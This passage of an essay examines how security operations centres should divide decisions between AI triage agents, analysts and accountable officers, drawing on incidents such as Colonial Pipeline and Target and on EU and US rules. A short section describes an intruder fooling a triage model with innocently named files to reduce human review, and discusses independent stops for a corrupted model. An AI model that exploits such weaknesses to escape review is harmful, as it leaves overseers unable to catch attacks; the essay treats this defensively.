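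To decide where such agents would help, they classified 29 SOC functions by how much thinking, attention and coordination each demands. Carrying out a technical command demands little of all three. Choosing a response takes a team, and estimating its effect on the business takes people from outside security. An action can therefore be easy to automate even when choosing it is difficult.

| Scheme | What determines autonomy | Containment without approval? | Tested in a working SOC? |
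|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Five properties of the action | Yes, inside an envelope | No, the paper is conceptual |
| Fatouros and colleagues | Action type, severity, confidence and reversibility | No | No, the evaluation plan has not been run |
| *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* | Complexity, risk and trust | Yes, from Level 3 | No, illustrated on a simulated network |
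| Yaich and colleagues | The role that suits the function | Yes, for some agents | No, prototypes are future work |

All four rules are therefore proposals, although parts of them resemble existing practice. Yaich and colleagues note that many organisations already let intrusion prevention systems isolate compromised computers under set conditions. That supports automating some containment, but it doesn't show that any of the rules assigns decisions better than an experienced SOC manager would.

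### The action envelope

Ghanem proposes the envelope for attacks that move too fast for people to approve each response. People make the decision before the attack, when they have time to consider the consequences, and the software applies it at machine speed. Suitable actions include slowing a flood of sign-in attempts, diverting attack traffic and isolating a computer that is sending out data.

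The payroll envelope sketched earlier lets the software disable an account for an hour after a suspicious sign-in and bulk download. The envelope should also limit how many accounts the software may disable, list accounts it may never act on, and let the analyst on duty stop the software. The accountable officer approves these terms.

Actions outside the envelope wait for approval. If an action can't wait, Ghanem would not make it available to the software. The organisation accepts that some attacks will succeed because the only action fast enough to stop them was too dangerous to delegate.

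Ghanem also predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions inside an envelope catches more errors than approving every action. Nobody has tested this, and it isn't obviously true. If the software takes 1,000 actions a day and ten are wrong, hurried approvers who notice a fifth of the errors would stop two a day. Auditors who carefully examine a sample of 50 actions and recognise 90% of the errors in it would find about one every two days. Auditing does better only if finding one error leads the SOC to fix a fault that causes many others, or if approvers notice almost none of the errors.

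### Routing the payroll case

Neither Ghanem nor Fatouros and colleagues discuss the payroll case, so these placings are inferences from their rules.

| Action | Ghanem | Fatouros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect sign-in history, device details and the pay calendar | L4 | No approval |
| End the session and disable the account for an hour | L3 | Countersignature |
| Keep the account disabled for longer | L2 | Countersignature |
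| Close the alert as harmless | L2 at most, unless an independent record confirms it | No approval, if triage includes closing |
| Shut down the payroll system on the eve of payday | L2 | Named approval |
| Send the regulator a notice about stolen records | L2 | Named approval |
| Stop raising alerts for sign-ins from that country | Always a human decision | Not covered |

The schemes differ most on disabling the account for an hour. Ghanem's approach seems better here, because the company could lose its salary records by waiting, while a mistaken block would make a travelling administrator lose an hour's work at 2 a.m. A mistaken block would do more harm if she had to release the pay run within that hour, so the envelope should exclude the period just before a payroll deadline or give the software a milder option, such as stopping the download without disabling the account.

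An action placed at L2 needs a person's approval, but the level doesn't specify whose. The night analyst can reasonably extend the block on one account, but shutting down payroll needs the accountable officer's approval because it commits the whole company to a late payday. A routing policy therefore needs to name approvers and deputies as well as levels, including someone who will answer the phone at night.

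### Five thousand reversible lockouts

When software acts on many accounts at once, the SOC has to judge how easily the whole batch can be reversed. Suppose an intruder tries stolen passwords on 5,000 accounts and the software disables every account. A help desk can reverse one lockout in about five minutes, but reversing all of them would take about 417 hours, more than a working week for ten people.

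Automatic expiry would restore the accounts without the help desk, but it would also restore any that the intruder really controls. A cap on lockouts also helps, and Ghanem recommends rate limits for temporary blocks. The intruder could still use up a cap of, say, 20 accounts an hour on decoys before using the account that matters. Once the cap is reached, the software could call an analyst and require a fresh second sign-in check on the remaining accounts, which disrupts staff less than a lockout.

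Locking out most of the company is a larger decision than locking out one employee, and the policy should send it to someone with the authority to make it. Having an analyst countersign each lockout isn't a real alternative, because 5,000 signatures at one minute each would take 83 hours, and the analyst would end up approving the batch with one click.

### What the CrowdStrike failure adds about scope

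On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's endpoint detection software, which runs on its customers' computers, caused a worldwide IT outage. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC as part of regular operations, to collect data on possible new attack techniques. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts.

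The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to several shortcomings, including a mismatch in the number of inputs the software handled. The program that checked updates before release also had a logic error. A SOC that relies on an automatic check to justify more autonomy should therefore test the check too.

Recovering from the update took much longer than releasing it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. An action that can be reversed on each computer can still disrupt many organisations for days when it reaches all their computers at once.

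CrowdStrike's remedies included staged deployment and more customer control over updates, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024). If the company had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected systems and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

The lesson about scope applies here too, although the update was neither an AI decision nor a response to a particular attack. A SOC can let software isolate one computer immediately while introducing a new isolation rule in stages, first on a few computers and then more widely. Staging works well for faults that people notice quickly, such as crashes. But a rule that wrongly closes alerts can pass through every stage without anyone complaining, so each stage also needs a review of closed cases.

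### A model that is confident and wrong

If review is reduced as the triage model's confidence rises, an intruder can get less review by deceiving the model. For example, an intruder downloading payroll data might give the files innocent names, making the model 97% confident that the download is an ordinary pay run.

Asking a second model helps only if it tends to make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio. Suppose the first model misses 5% of attacks, and the second misses 10% of independently chosen test attacks. If their errors were unrelated, 0.5% of attacks would get past both. But if the second model misses 40% of the attacks that the first one missed, 2% get past both, which is four times as many, so the ratio is 4. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors have become more alike as the models have improved, so buying the second model from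 another vendor doesn't guarantee that its errors will be unrelated to the first's.

It is safer to route cases by facts that the model can't change. The SOC could require human review for every bulk download by a payroll account, whatever the model concludes. Canale's best-performing design, described earlier, similarly sent high-risk alerts to analysts before the language model could close them.

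### An action that IT can reverse but a ward cannot

Suppose software isolates a hospital computer that nurses use to check drug doses. The IT department can reconnect it in a minute, but the ward can't undo a dose that a patient missed or received twice in the meantime. Someone who assesses only the technical command would overlook this and call the isolation reversible.

Ghanem's framework covers software security and leaves systems with physical effects for separate treatment. Its definition of an envelope is still a useful starting point, because it requires that someone can reverse the action within a time the organisation can tolerate. The ward has to set that time. It may manage without the connection for an hour if it has current paper charts, but not at all if a machine supporting a patient depends on it.

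Fatouros and colleagues would probably require approval from a named person, because the containment has side effects. Requiring approval protects the ward from hasty isolation, but delay is also dangerous if malware is spreading to other wards. Security staff and clinicians should agree on a response for each type of machine before an attack. For some machines, the software might block internet access but keep the connection to patient records. For others, it might only alert a named clinician and an analyst, who decide together.

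### What a handover must contain

An escalation transfers a decision to someone who hasn't followed the case, often at short notice. Ghanem's conditions for effective review require that the person receives the evidence, its source, the machine's uncertainty and the limits that apply. A usable handover also needs the available choices and the time by which someone must choose. In the payroll case, it might contain:

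- **Evidence.** The account signed in from a new country at 02:10 and began a bulk download. The software disabled it at 02:11. Each statement links to its log entry.
- **What nobody could check.** The administrator didn't answer her phone, and the software has no access to travel bookings. A search for other accounts using the same network address found nothing, but it covered only the past hour.
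- **Options.** Extend the block, restore the account without download rights, or shut down the payroll system. Each option states its effect on the pay run.
- **Deadline.** The block ends at 03:11 unless someone extends it. If nobody responds by 02:40, the case goes to the deputy, who then has about half an hour to decide.

The unchecked items matter because triage agents often treat an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong. A recipient who sees only "no other accounts affected" can't tell whether the agent searched a year of records or one hour of records.

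Fatouros and colleagues provide much of this structure by requiring each finding to include references to evidence, the searches behind it, a confidence score and recommended actions marked by how reversible they are. The required fields don't include failed checks or a decision deadline, although the system tracks deadlines elsewhere. A SOC could easily add both fields.

Seeing the software's verdict can sway the recipient, as it did in the Microsoft trial. The handover can therefore list the options without ranking them and show the software's preference only after the recipient has recorded a judgement.

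### Alerts without action at Target

The 2013 breach of the US retailer Target shows what can happen when alerts reach people and nobody acts on them. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the events, drawing on press coverage and expert analyses.

On 30 November the attackers installed software for moving stolen data, and they updated it around midnight on 2 December. Target's detection system, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert each time. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team neither responded to the FireEye alerts nor allowed the system to delete the malware automatically. Data began leaving on 2 December, and Target learned of the breach only when the US Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December. The thieves took information on as many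 as 110 million customers.

Staff had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first transfer of data, so an analyst could have spent hours on the alert and still approved a response in time. Giving the system advance permission to delete or quarantine the file would also have helped, because it wouldn't have depended on anyone responding.

One FireEye alert reportedly carried only the generic label "malware.binary". The Senate staff suggest that Target's team may have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. The system had reportedly also identified the outside servers the data would go to. A handover that combined that destination with the antivirus warning about the same server would have made a much stronger case for action.

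The Senate report doesn't establish who read the alerts or why they did nothing, so it is uncertain whether better wording would have changed the outcome. Target's chief financial officer told the committee that the company was asking "hard questions regarding the judgments that were made at that time", according to Advisen (2014). A SOC can at least keep a case from being dropped because nobody responded. If nobody accepts an urgent escalation by its deadline, the escalation should go to another named person or trigger an action that the officer has approved in advance.

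### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

Passing a case up also depends on analysts explaining what they found. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this with 12 analysts at one European SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six past cases from their own SOC, using their normal tools but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was real and wrote down why.

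They judged 60 of the 72 answers correctly, or 83%. Since four of the six cases were false alarms, someone who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions, or 37%, came with a valid explanation. (The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23, which barely changes the share.)

The gap between correct verdicts and proper explanations varied widely by case. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight explained it properly, because the asset database identified the scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed an alarm about software developers' network traffic, but only one could explain it. Some said the traffic felt normal. Others wrote little more than the alert's name or that the security system had blocked something.

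Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. The best performers compared several fields and cross-checked sources.

The study can't show that analysts generally decide without understanding. They had about five minutes per case, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The researchers also had to judge which explanations were good enough, and initially agreed on 82% of their ratings. One case is also uncertain because they call it "a true alarm" in a footnote but score it as a false one.

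Still, the results are a problem for any scheme that relies on written reasons. A senior officer who receives "looks normal" can't check the judgement, even if it is right. Asking for a longer explanation may only produce more text. The SOC could instead require the analyst to attach the record they based the judgement on, such as the scanner's entry in the asset database, and state what it shows. The next person can then check the judgement against that record.

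## The accountable senior officer: what the role is for

The accountable officer sees the few cases that analysts escalate and almost none of the alerts that software closes, but must answer for all of them. This is reasonable because answering for a decision is different from making it.

### Doing, being responsible, being accountable and being liable

In the payroll case, four different parties can stand in four different relations to the same block on an account.

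| Relation | Meaning | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Carrying out the action | The software disables the administrator's account at 02:11 |
| Being responsible | Having a duty to see that a particular task goes well | The night analyst must investigate before the block ends at 03:11 |
| Being accountable | Having to explain the result and the arrangements behind it, and to correct them | The officer explains why the software could block payroll accounts and why one analyst covered the night |
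| Being legally liable | Facing a penalty or a claim for compensation | The company may owe a fine, or damages to staff whose records the intruder took |

Companies use these words differently. Many have charts in which "responsible" means whoever does the work, so a policy should define its terms. Liability is the one relation a company can't assign as it likes, because statutes and court decisions determine it. Naming the CISO as accountable in a policy doesn't by itself make the CISO liable, and it doesn't release the board from its own duties.

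### Why the duty to answer stays with people

An organisation can hand work to software that does it well enough, but whoever answers for the work must also be able to give reasons, bear a penalty and change the arrangements that led to a mistake. An LLM can write an explanation of why it closed an alert, though the explanation may not describe what actually caused the verdict. It can't bear a penalty such as losing its post, or change the arrangements, such as by hiring a second analyst for the night shift.

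Software also can't be held legally accountable, because legal duties attach only to human beings and to legal persons such as companies. If a regulator tried to fine a triage agent, the company that runs it would pay. Ghanem argues that current rules therefore don't permit organisations to delegate accountability to a machine. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the software is, but Ghanem adds that a jurisdiction could change its rules, and the question would then have to be reconsidered.

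A company is already a legal person, so it could face legal action even if it never named an accountable officer. The case for naming one therefore has to rest on how organisations behave.

### The decisions usually kept for this layer

Some decisions commit the whole organisation, and an analyst on shift has neither the authority nor the information to make them:

- **Setting the action envelope.** An error in one verdict affects one case, while an error in the envelope affects every case it covers. Ghanem would record each widening of the envelope against the person who approved it.
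- **Accepting the remaining risk.** Every setting of the triage software lets some attacks through, and someone has to decide how many are tolerable.
- **Shutting down a business service.** Security staff can estimate the damage from an attack but usually not the cost of a late payday.
- **Paying a ransom.** Payment funds criminals, may breach sanctions law and buys no guarantee that the systems will work again.
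- **Notifying regulators and investors.** The company commits itself to an account of the facts while it is still finding them out.

Accepting risk can be the most expensive item on the list. In the example of a SOC with 2,000 alerts a day, the more cautious setting cut missed attacks from one a day to one every five days but sent analysts 199 more alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, that is about 50 hours of work, or eight more analysts on duty every day. Choosing between the settings means weighing roughly 290 extra missed attacks a year against eight extra shifts a day, so only someone who controls the budget can really choose.

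Different people make these decisions. A CISO may set the limits on automated action, while the chief executive decides whether to pay a ransom and lawyers and finance staff decide what investors need to know. The Colonial Pipeline attack shows how these decisions can be divided in an emergency.

### Colonial Pipeline: who stopped the fuel and who paid

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted the company's office computer systems and demanded payment for the key. The company then faced two of the decisions listed above, and different people made them.

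Blount (2021), Colonial's chief executive, described the pipeline shutdown to a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*. An employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. The supervisor didn't need the chief executive's permission, because everyone at Colonial, down to operators in the field, has "stop work authority" if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk.

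Other accounts credit Blount with the shutdown. Fortune (2021) reported that he defended his own decisions to stop the fuel and to pay. In the hearing transcript published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he calls the shutdown "my decision and the employees' decision", but elsewhere in the hearing he attributes it to the control-room supervisor, as his written testimony does in more detail. Most likely, the supervisor made the decision and Blount, as the chief executive accountable for that delegated power, took ownership of it afterwards.

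Blount himself decided to pay the ransom of about $4.4 million. He told senators that he chose to negotiate on the evening of 7 May and that the company paid the next day. He knew that the FBI discourages such payments, and he didn't know how much of the network the attack had affected. Colonial had an emergency response process and had rehearsed cyberattacks, but its plan contained no guidance on ransoms. The company hired lawyers and negotiators that day, who checked repeatedly whether DarkSide was on the US sanctions list.

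It is unclear how much the payment helped. Blount called the decryption tool useful but imperfect. The company also had good backups, though its investigators needed days to work through them. The Department of Justice later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins, but Blount could not have counted on that when he decided to pay.

#### What the halt means for reserved decisions

The supervisor's order is a reason to question whether only a senior officer should shut down a business service. If the supervisor had waited for the chief executive, malware might have reached the equipment that controls the pipeline. Colonial therefore gave everyone the power to stop the pipeline. The shutdown took about 15 minutes, but the company only began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later. During that time people panic-bought fuel, and a senator said nearly 16,000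 filling stations ran dry.

By the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline controls. Blount argued that even a 1% chance would have justified the halt. If the halt would have prevented all the harm from compromised controls, a 1% chance justifies it only when that harm would be more than 100 times as bad as the shutdown. That may be true of a fuel pipeline, where a fault can kill people, but a supervisor can't work it out at five in the morning. Senior officers can decide this in advance and include it in the rule on who may stop which operations.

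Who should have the authority to halt a system will differ between systems. Letting any operator halt a pipeline makes sense if continuing could endanger lives. Leaving a payroll system running the night before payday poses no such danger, and the night analyst has time to call the senior officer first. In both cases, senior officers can keep the decision to restart, because by then they usually have more time and evidence.

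Nothing in Blount's testimony suggests that AI took part in either decision, but the division would matter just as much if it had. An officer could authorise software to halt a service under stated conditions, as Colonial authorised its supervisor, but would have to defend those conditions afterwards.

### What the law requires, and of whom

The main European law here is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called NIS2. It covers organisations it classes as "essential" or "important", in sectors such as energy, transport and health. As a directive, it applies to these organisations through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. Many missed that deadline, so the details depend on the country.

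Since 17 January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It binds them directly because it is a regulation. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on disclosing cyber incidents.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 20 | Management bodies, such as boards, of covered organisations | Approve security measures, oversee them and take training |
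| NIS2, Article 23 | The organisation | Report significant incidents within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |
| DORA, Article 5 | Management bodies of financial firms | Bear ultimate responsibility for technology risk, set the tolerance for it and allocate a budget |
| SEC rule, Form 8-K Item 1.05 | US companies that file public reports with the SEC | Disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material |

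None of these provisions makes the CISO the accountable person. Article 20 of NIS2 and Article 5 of DORA don't cover a CISO who isn't a member of the board, although national law or an employment contract may add duties. Some regulators do impose duties on the CISO. New York's financial regulator, for example, requires the firms it supervises to appoint a CISO, who must sign an annual statement on compliance along with the highest-ranking executive.

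#### What a board answers for under NIS2

Article 20 of the NIS2 Directive (European Union, 2022) requires member states to ensure that management bodies "can be held liable" if their organisation breaches Article 21. That article requires security measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" given the organisation's size, its exposure to risk, the cost and the state of the art. An organisation therefore doesn't automatically breach Article 21 when an analyst or a machine misses a single attack.

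Article 21 also requires procedures for assessing whether the security measures work. A board would struggle to meet this requirement if it let software close alerts and nobody measured how many of them were real attacks. This is an inference from the text, since no court ruling described here has applied Article 21 to automated triage. It suggests that boards face more legal risk from untested arrangements than from individual wrong verdicts.

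If an essential organisation ignores a regulator's orders, Article 32 allows the regulator to ask the competent national body or court to temporarily bar a chief executive from managing the organisation.

#### When the reporting clocks start

Article 23 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Under the same article, notifying doesn't in itself increase the organisation's liability, which removes one reason to delay.

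Suppose the payroll theft counts as significant and the company becomes aware of it at 02:40 on a Friday. The early warning is due by 02:40 on Saturday and the notification by 02:40 on Monday. If the company could reach its senior people only during weekday office hours, it would have only Friday to get their approval for both reports.

Article 23 doesn't specify whether an organisation is "aware" of something that only its software has processed. If an agent identified the theft at 02:15 but nobody opened the case until Monday, the company could argue that it learned of the theft only on Monday. A regulator could reply that the company chose a system in which nobody would read the finding for three days. The accountable officer can avoid the dispute by requiring the software to alert a person at once when it finds a possible reportable incident.

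The SEC's clock starts later, when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. If it decides on a Monday, the disclosure is due on Friday, unless the US Attorney General allows a delay for national security or public safety. A triage agent can supply facts for this decision, but an alert's technical severity doesn't determine whether the incident matters to investors.

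#### The position in December 2026

The EU's reporting rules may soon change. In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that national governments had agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council wants one entry point for incident reports in each member state, whereas the European Commission had proposed one for the whole EU. The Council also supports a longer deadline for reporting personal data breaches, which would matter in the payroll case.

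These changes aren't law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament would begin only after its members had agreed their own position. The reported changes to incident reporting would affect where and when organisations file, but not the board's duty to approve and oversee security.

The SEC's rules are less settled. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the SEC appears to be reviewing Regulation S-K, its main rules on non-financial disclosure, line by line, and some final rules from its wider programme are expected in early 2027. Regulation S-K requires companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk. The four-day deadline is in a separate form, but a company planning for 2027 should check both for changes.

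### The Sullivan and Brown cases

Two American cases have made CISOs worry about personal liability. Both concerned what security chiefs disclosed or said about security, and neither involved a decision by AI.

In November 2016, Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, gave sworn testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which was investigating Uber's security after a 2014 breach. Ten days later he learned that hackers had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. Prosecutors alleged that he hid the new breach from the FTC. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

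In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a serious crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him in 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. It rejected the defence's argument that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact and so left no crime to conceal.

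Uber and Colonial both paid criminals, but Colonial contacted the FBI within hours. Sullivan's convictions were for concealment, so they don't establish that a security chief is criminally liable for suffering a breach or failing to detect one.

Timothy Brown was the CISO of SolarWinds, whose network management software carried malicious code to customers after attackers tampered with its updates. The SEC sued the company and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors by overstating the company's security practices and understating known risks. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, but allowed fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

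The Brown case therefore ended without a trial, and no court decided whether he had misled anyone. Neither case settled whether an officer is liable for a machine's wrong verdict, how much human review is enough, or whether approving an action envelope counts as approving each action within it.

The cases do point to a risk for organisations that use automated triage. If a company's website promised customers that trained analysts review every alert but its software closed most of them, the officer who approved that false promise would have a problem even if the software never missed an attack. An officer should check public statements about human oversight against what the SOC actually does.

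### The argument for a named officer

If the law is often satisfied with a company or a board, an organisation needs some other reason to put one person in charge. Ghanem's account of what people must still do suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Someone must have authority over the staff, money and limits on which the security operation depends.
2. Someone must expect to answer for how they use that authority, because the expectation makes them more careful.
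3. Someone must be able to stop the system from outside it.
4. The same person should hold all three, because each works badly without the others.

The first premise is the best supported. Many failures blamed on a verdict have causes that no analyst controls, such as an unstaffed night shift or a log that the software can't read. Some of the questions to Blount at the Senate hearing were about resources. The attackers had entered through an old remote-access account that had no second sign-in check and that the company's own security tests had missed. One senator cited a report that Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in 2018 and asked what it spent each year on cybersecurity. Blount replied that it had invested over $200 million in IT in five years, an average of about $40 million a year for all IT. A control-room supervisor could have answered for the halt, but hardly for how the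 company divided money between its owners and IT.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Ghanem asserts that people behave differently when they expect to justify a deployment, but offers no measurement. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a related idea in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a laboratory study of people working with an automated aid. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. But the participants performed the task themselves, and an executive who sets a budget months earlier may respond differently. Fear of having to answer for a failure can also lead someone to hide it, as Sullivan did. Expecting to justify a deployment probably helps most when officers can report bad news without losing their jobs for reporting it.

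Ghanem bases the third premise on the risk that an attacker has deceived or corrupted the model. Any check that relies on the same model may then fail too, so the means of stopping the system must work independently of that model. The stop could be automatic, with a simple fixed-rule program disconnecting the triage agent when it closes far more alerts than usual, but a person has to set the threshold and decide to trust the program. Colonial shows that the officer needn't be the only person who can stop the system, but the officer has to make sure that someone can do so at any hour and that the stop works.

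The fourth premise is the weakest, since an organisation can divide the powers. NIS2 and DORA both give important duties to the whole management body. But if the finance director controls staffing, the head of IT controls the software and the CISO answers for missed attacks, each can blame the other two. The board can settle such a dispute at its next meeting, but not during an intrusion. It should therefore keep the duties the law gives it and name one officer who can act between meetings, with authority that matches the officer's responsibilities.

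### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a deeper objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Machines that learn make both conditions harder to meet, because their behaviour comes from training and experience rather than from rules someone wrote. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility identify nobody to blame for some of the harm the machines cause.

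The objection applies to a triage agent. If the agent closes the payroll alert, the officer couldn't have predicted that and may never learn exactly why it happened. On this view, naming an officer as accountable for events outside their control hides the gap.

Part of the gap closes if the officer answers for the deployment. No one can predict each verdict, but a SOC can estimate how often the software misses attacks of known types. If the officer accepts a setting that misses one attack in 20, missed attacks are an expected result of that choice. The officer also controls when the software may run. AIDA's results showed how much changing the model can matter, so an officer who let a vendor replace the model without a new test couldn't fairly claim that the results were unpredictable.

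Some of the gap remains. Suppose the SOC tested its software properly, staffed its shifts and set cautious limits, and an intruder still got past using a method nobody had foreseen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that. But the employees whose records the intruder took can still expect an explanation, the company may owe them compensation, and someone has to change the system. Matthias's argument is therefore a good reason to limit blame, but it doesn't justify leaving the duty to explain and repair unassigned.

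### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that people near an automated system, even those with little control, can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying manually at that altitude, had to take over with confusing information. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors.

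In a SOC, the analyst is the obvious person to blame for a missed attack. If a company required a small team to review 2,000 alerts a day, the analysts could give each alert only a hurried look. When they missed an attack, the records would show an analyst's name beside the approval, although the analyst had no say in the number of alerts, the staffing or the software.

Naming an accountable officer moves the blame away from the analyst, but it can create a second crumple zone higher up. A CISO may have been refused more staff, or may be unable to delay a product that another department bought. If that CISO takes the blame for a breach, the organisation has protected the people who made the decisive choices.

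### Answering for design, staffing and limits

The best reply to both objections is that an officer should answer for how the system is set up and run, and the organisation should give the officer the powers this requires. The pairs below are inferred from the arguments above, not taken from any statute.

| The officer answers for | The officer needs the power to |
|---|---|
| What the software may do alone | Narrow or suspend the envelope at once |
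| Whether analysts have time to review cases | Hire staff, or reduce the work sent to them |
| How many attacks the software misses | Order tests and reviews of closed alerts |
| Changes to the model | Refuse a vendor's update until the SOC has tested it |
| Whether someone can stop the system | Schedule drills that may interrupt the business |

Where the senior officer lacks a power, somebody else should answer for the outcome. For example, if only the finance director can approve night staff, the finance director should answer for an empty night shift. Before accepting the role, a CISO can compare the two columns and ask the board to fill the gaps.

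Officers should still answer for an individual verdict when the decision came to them personally, such as a request to shut down payroll, or when they knew about a fault and did nothing. If analysts had reported three times that the software dismisses downloads by payroll staff, a fourth wrongly closed alert would result as much from the officer's inaction as from the model's error.

Officers who write down the miss rate they accept, the evidence for it and their reasons before an attack will find it much harder to excuse a missed attack as one the software was bound to miss. Without that record, this standard could let them off too easily, because they could use the same excuse after any missed attack. If an officer had accepted one missed attack every five days, or 73 a year, and the SOC later finds 150, the officer has to explain why the estimate was wrong and why nobody noticed sooner.

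A written record also protects a careful officer. A CISO may ask for eight more analysts and state how many attacks the SOC would probably miss without them. If the board refuses in writing because it prefers to save the money, it has accepted the risk, and the board rather than the CISO should explain the choice after a breach.

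## Approval without judgement: when oversight is only apparent

An accountable officer can't look at every case and so depends on records. Many of these are approvals, which consist of a decision, a name and a time. An approval can have every field filled in even though the person named never considered refusing.

Rubber-stamping means recording approval of a machine decision without forming a judgement that could have led to refusal. An approver has rubber-stamped a decision, even a correct one, if she would still have approved it had the case contained the kind of error she is there to catch. The definition excludes relying on a tool for good reasons, making an honest mistake, and acting under authority that a senior officer has openly given to the software.

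### Four identical log entries

Suppose the payroll alert arrives on four different nights. Each time, the triage agent recommends closing it as harmless because a travel booking explains the foreign sign-in. The ticket system requires an analyst's name to close a case. The log for each night shows that the agent recommended closing the case and the analyst on duty approved this 40 seconds after opening it.

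| Analyst | What she did | What the approval was |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Confirmed that the booking was the administrator's and covered that night. She left the rest to the agent, because the SOC had tested its closures of this kind | Justified reliance |
| Beth | Read the booking but misread the return date, which was the day before | Honest mistake |
| Carla | Entered her name without reading, because a written policy lets the agent close alerts that a booking explains | Openly delegated authority |
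| Dina | Entered her name while working on another case, and would have done the same without a booking | Rubber-stamping |

Anna's judgement was narrow but real, since she would have refused if the booking had been missing. Her reliance is justified only for what the SOC's tests cover, and would no longer be justified if the vendor changed the model. Carla made no judgement about the case, but the officer who approved the policy had already made the decision. Her entry looks like an individual review only because the ticket system has no field for closures under a policy. Dina's company believes someone examined the case, and it may tell customers so.

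Outcomes don't distinguish the four either. If the administrator was travelling on Dina's night, Dina's closure was correct, while Beth's mistake may have let a thief finish the download. A manager who reviewed only the cases that went wrong would discipline Beth and never notice Dina.

Rubber-stamping removes the protection that a second check should add. Suppose the agent wrongly clears 5% of attacks. If the analyst misses 17% of those, as unassisted analysts did in the Microsoft trial, 0.85% of all attacks get past both. If the analyst misses 46%, as analysts who saw the agent's verdict did, 2.3% get past both. If the analyst approves everything, all 5% get through, as many as with no analyst, even though two checks are recorded.

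### What a real judgement requires

A person can judge a machine's decision only if she has the information that would reveal an error, the competence to recognise it and the time to look. She also needs the authority to refuse without penalty. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. They warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

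Documented cases from SOCs are scarce, so the failures in this table are illustrations.

| Condition | How it can fail for an analyst | How it can fail for a senior officer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent's summary omits the searches that found nothing | The monthly report counts closures but doesn't estimate missed attacks |
| Competence | A junior analyst can't interpret the cloud logs behind the verdict | The officer doesn't know how much a new model can change the miss rate |
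| Time | The queue leaves less than a minute per alert | The report is one of 30 papers for a one-hour meeting |
| Authority to refuse | A contractor's analyst can add a note but can't keep the case open | The finance director has already fixed the staffing that the report assumes |
| No penalty for refusing | Each refusal lowers the analyst's count of closed cases | Refusal would delay a launch that the chief executive has announced |

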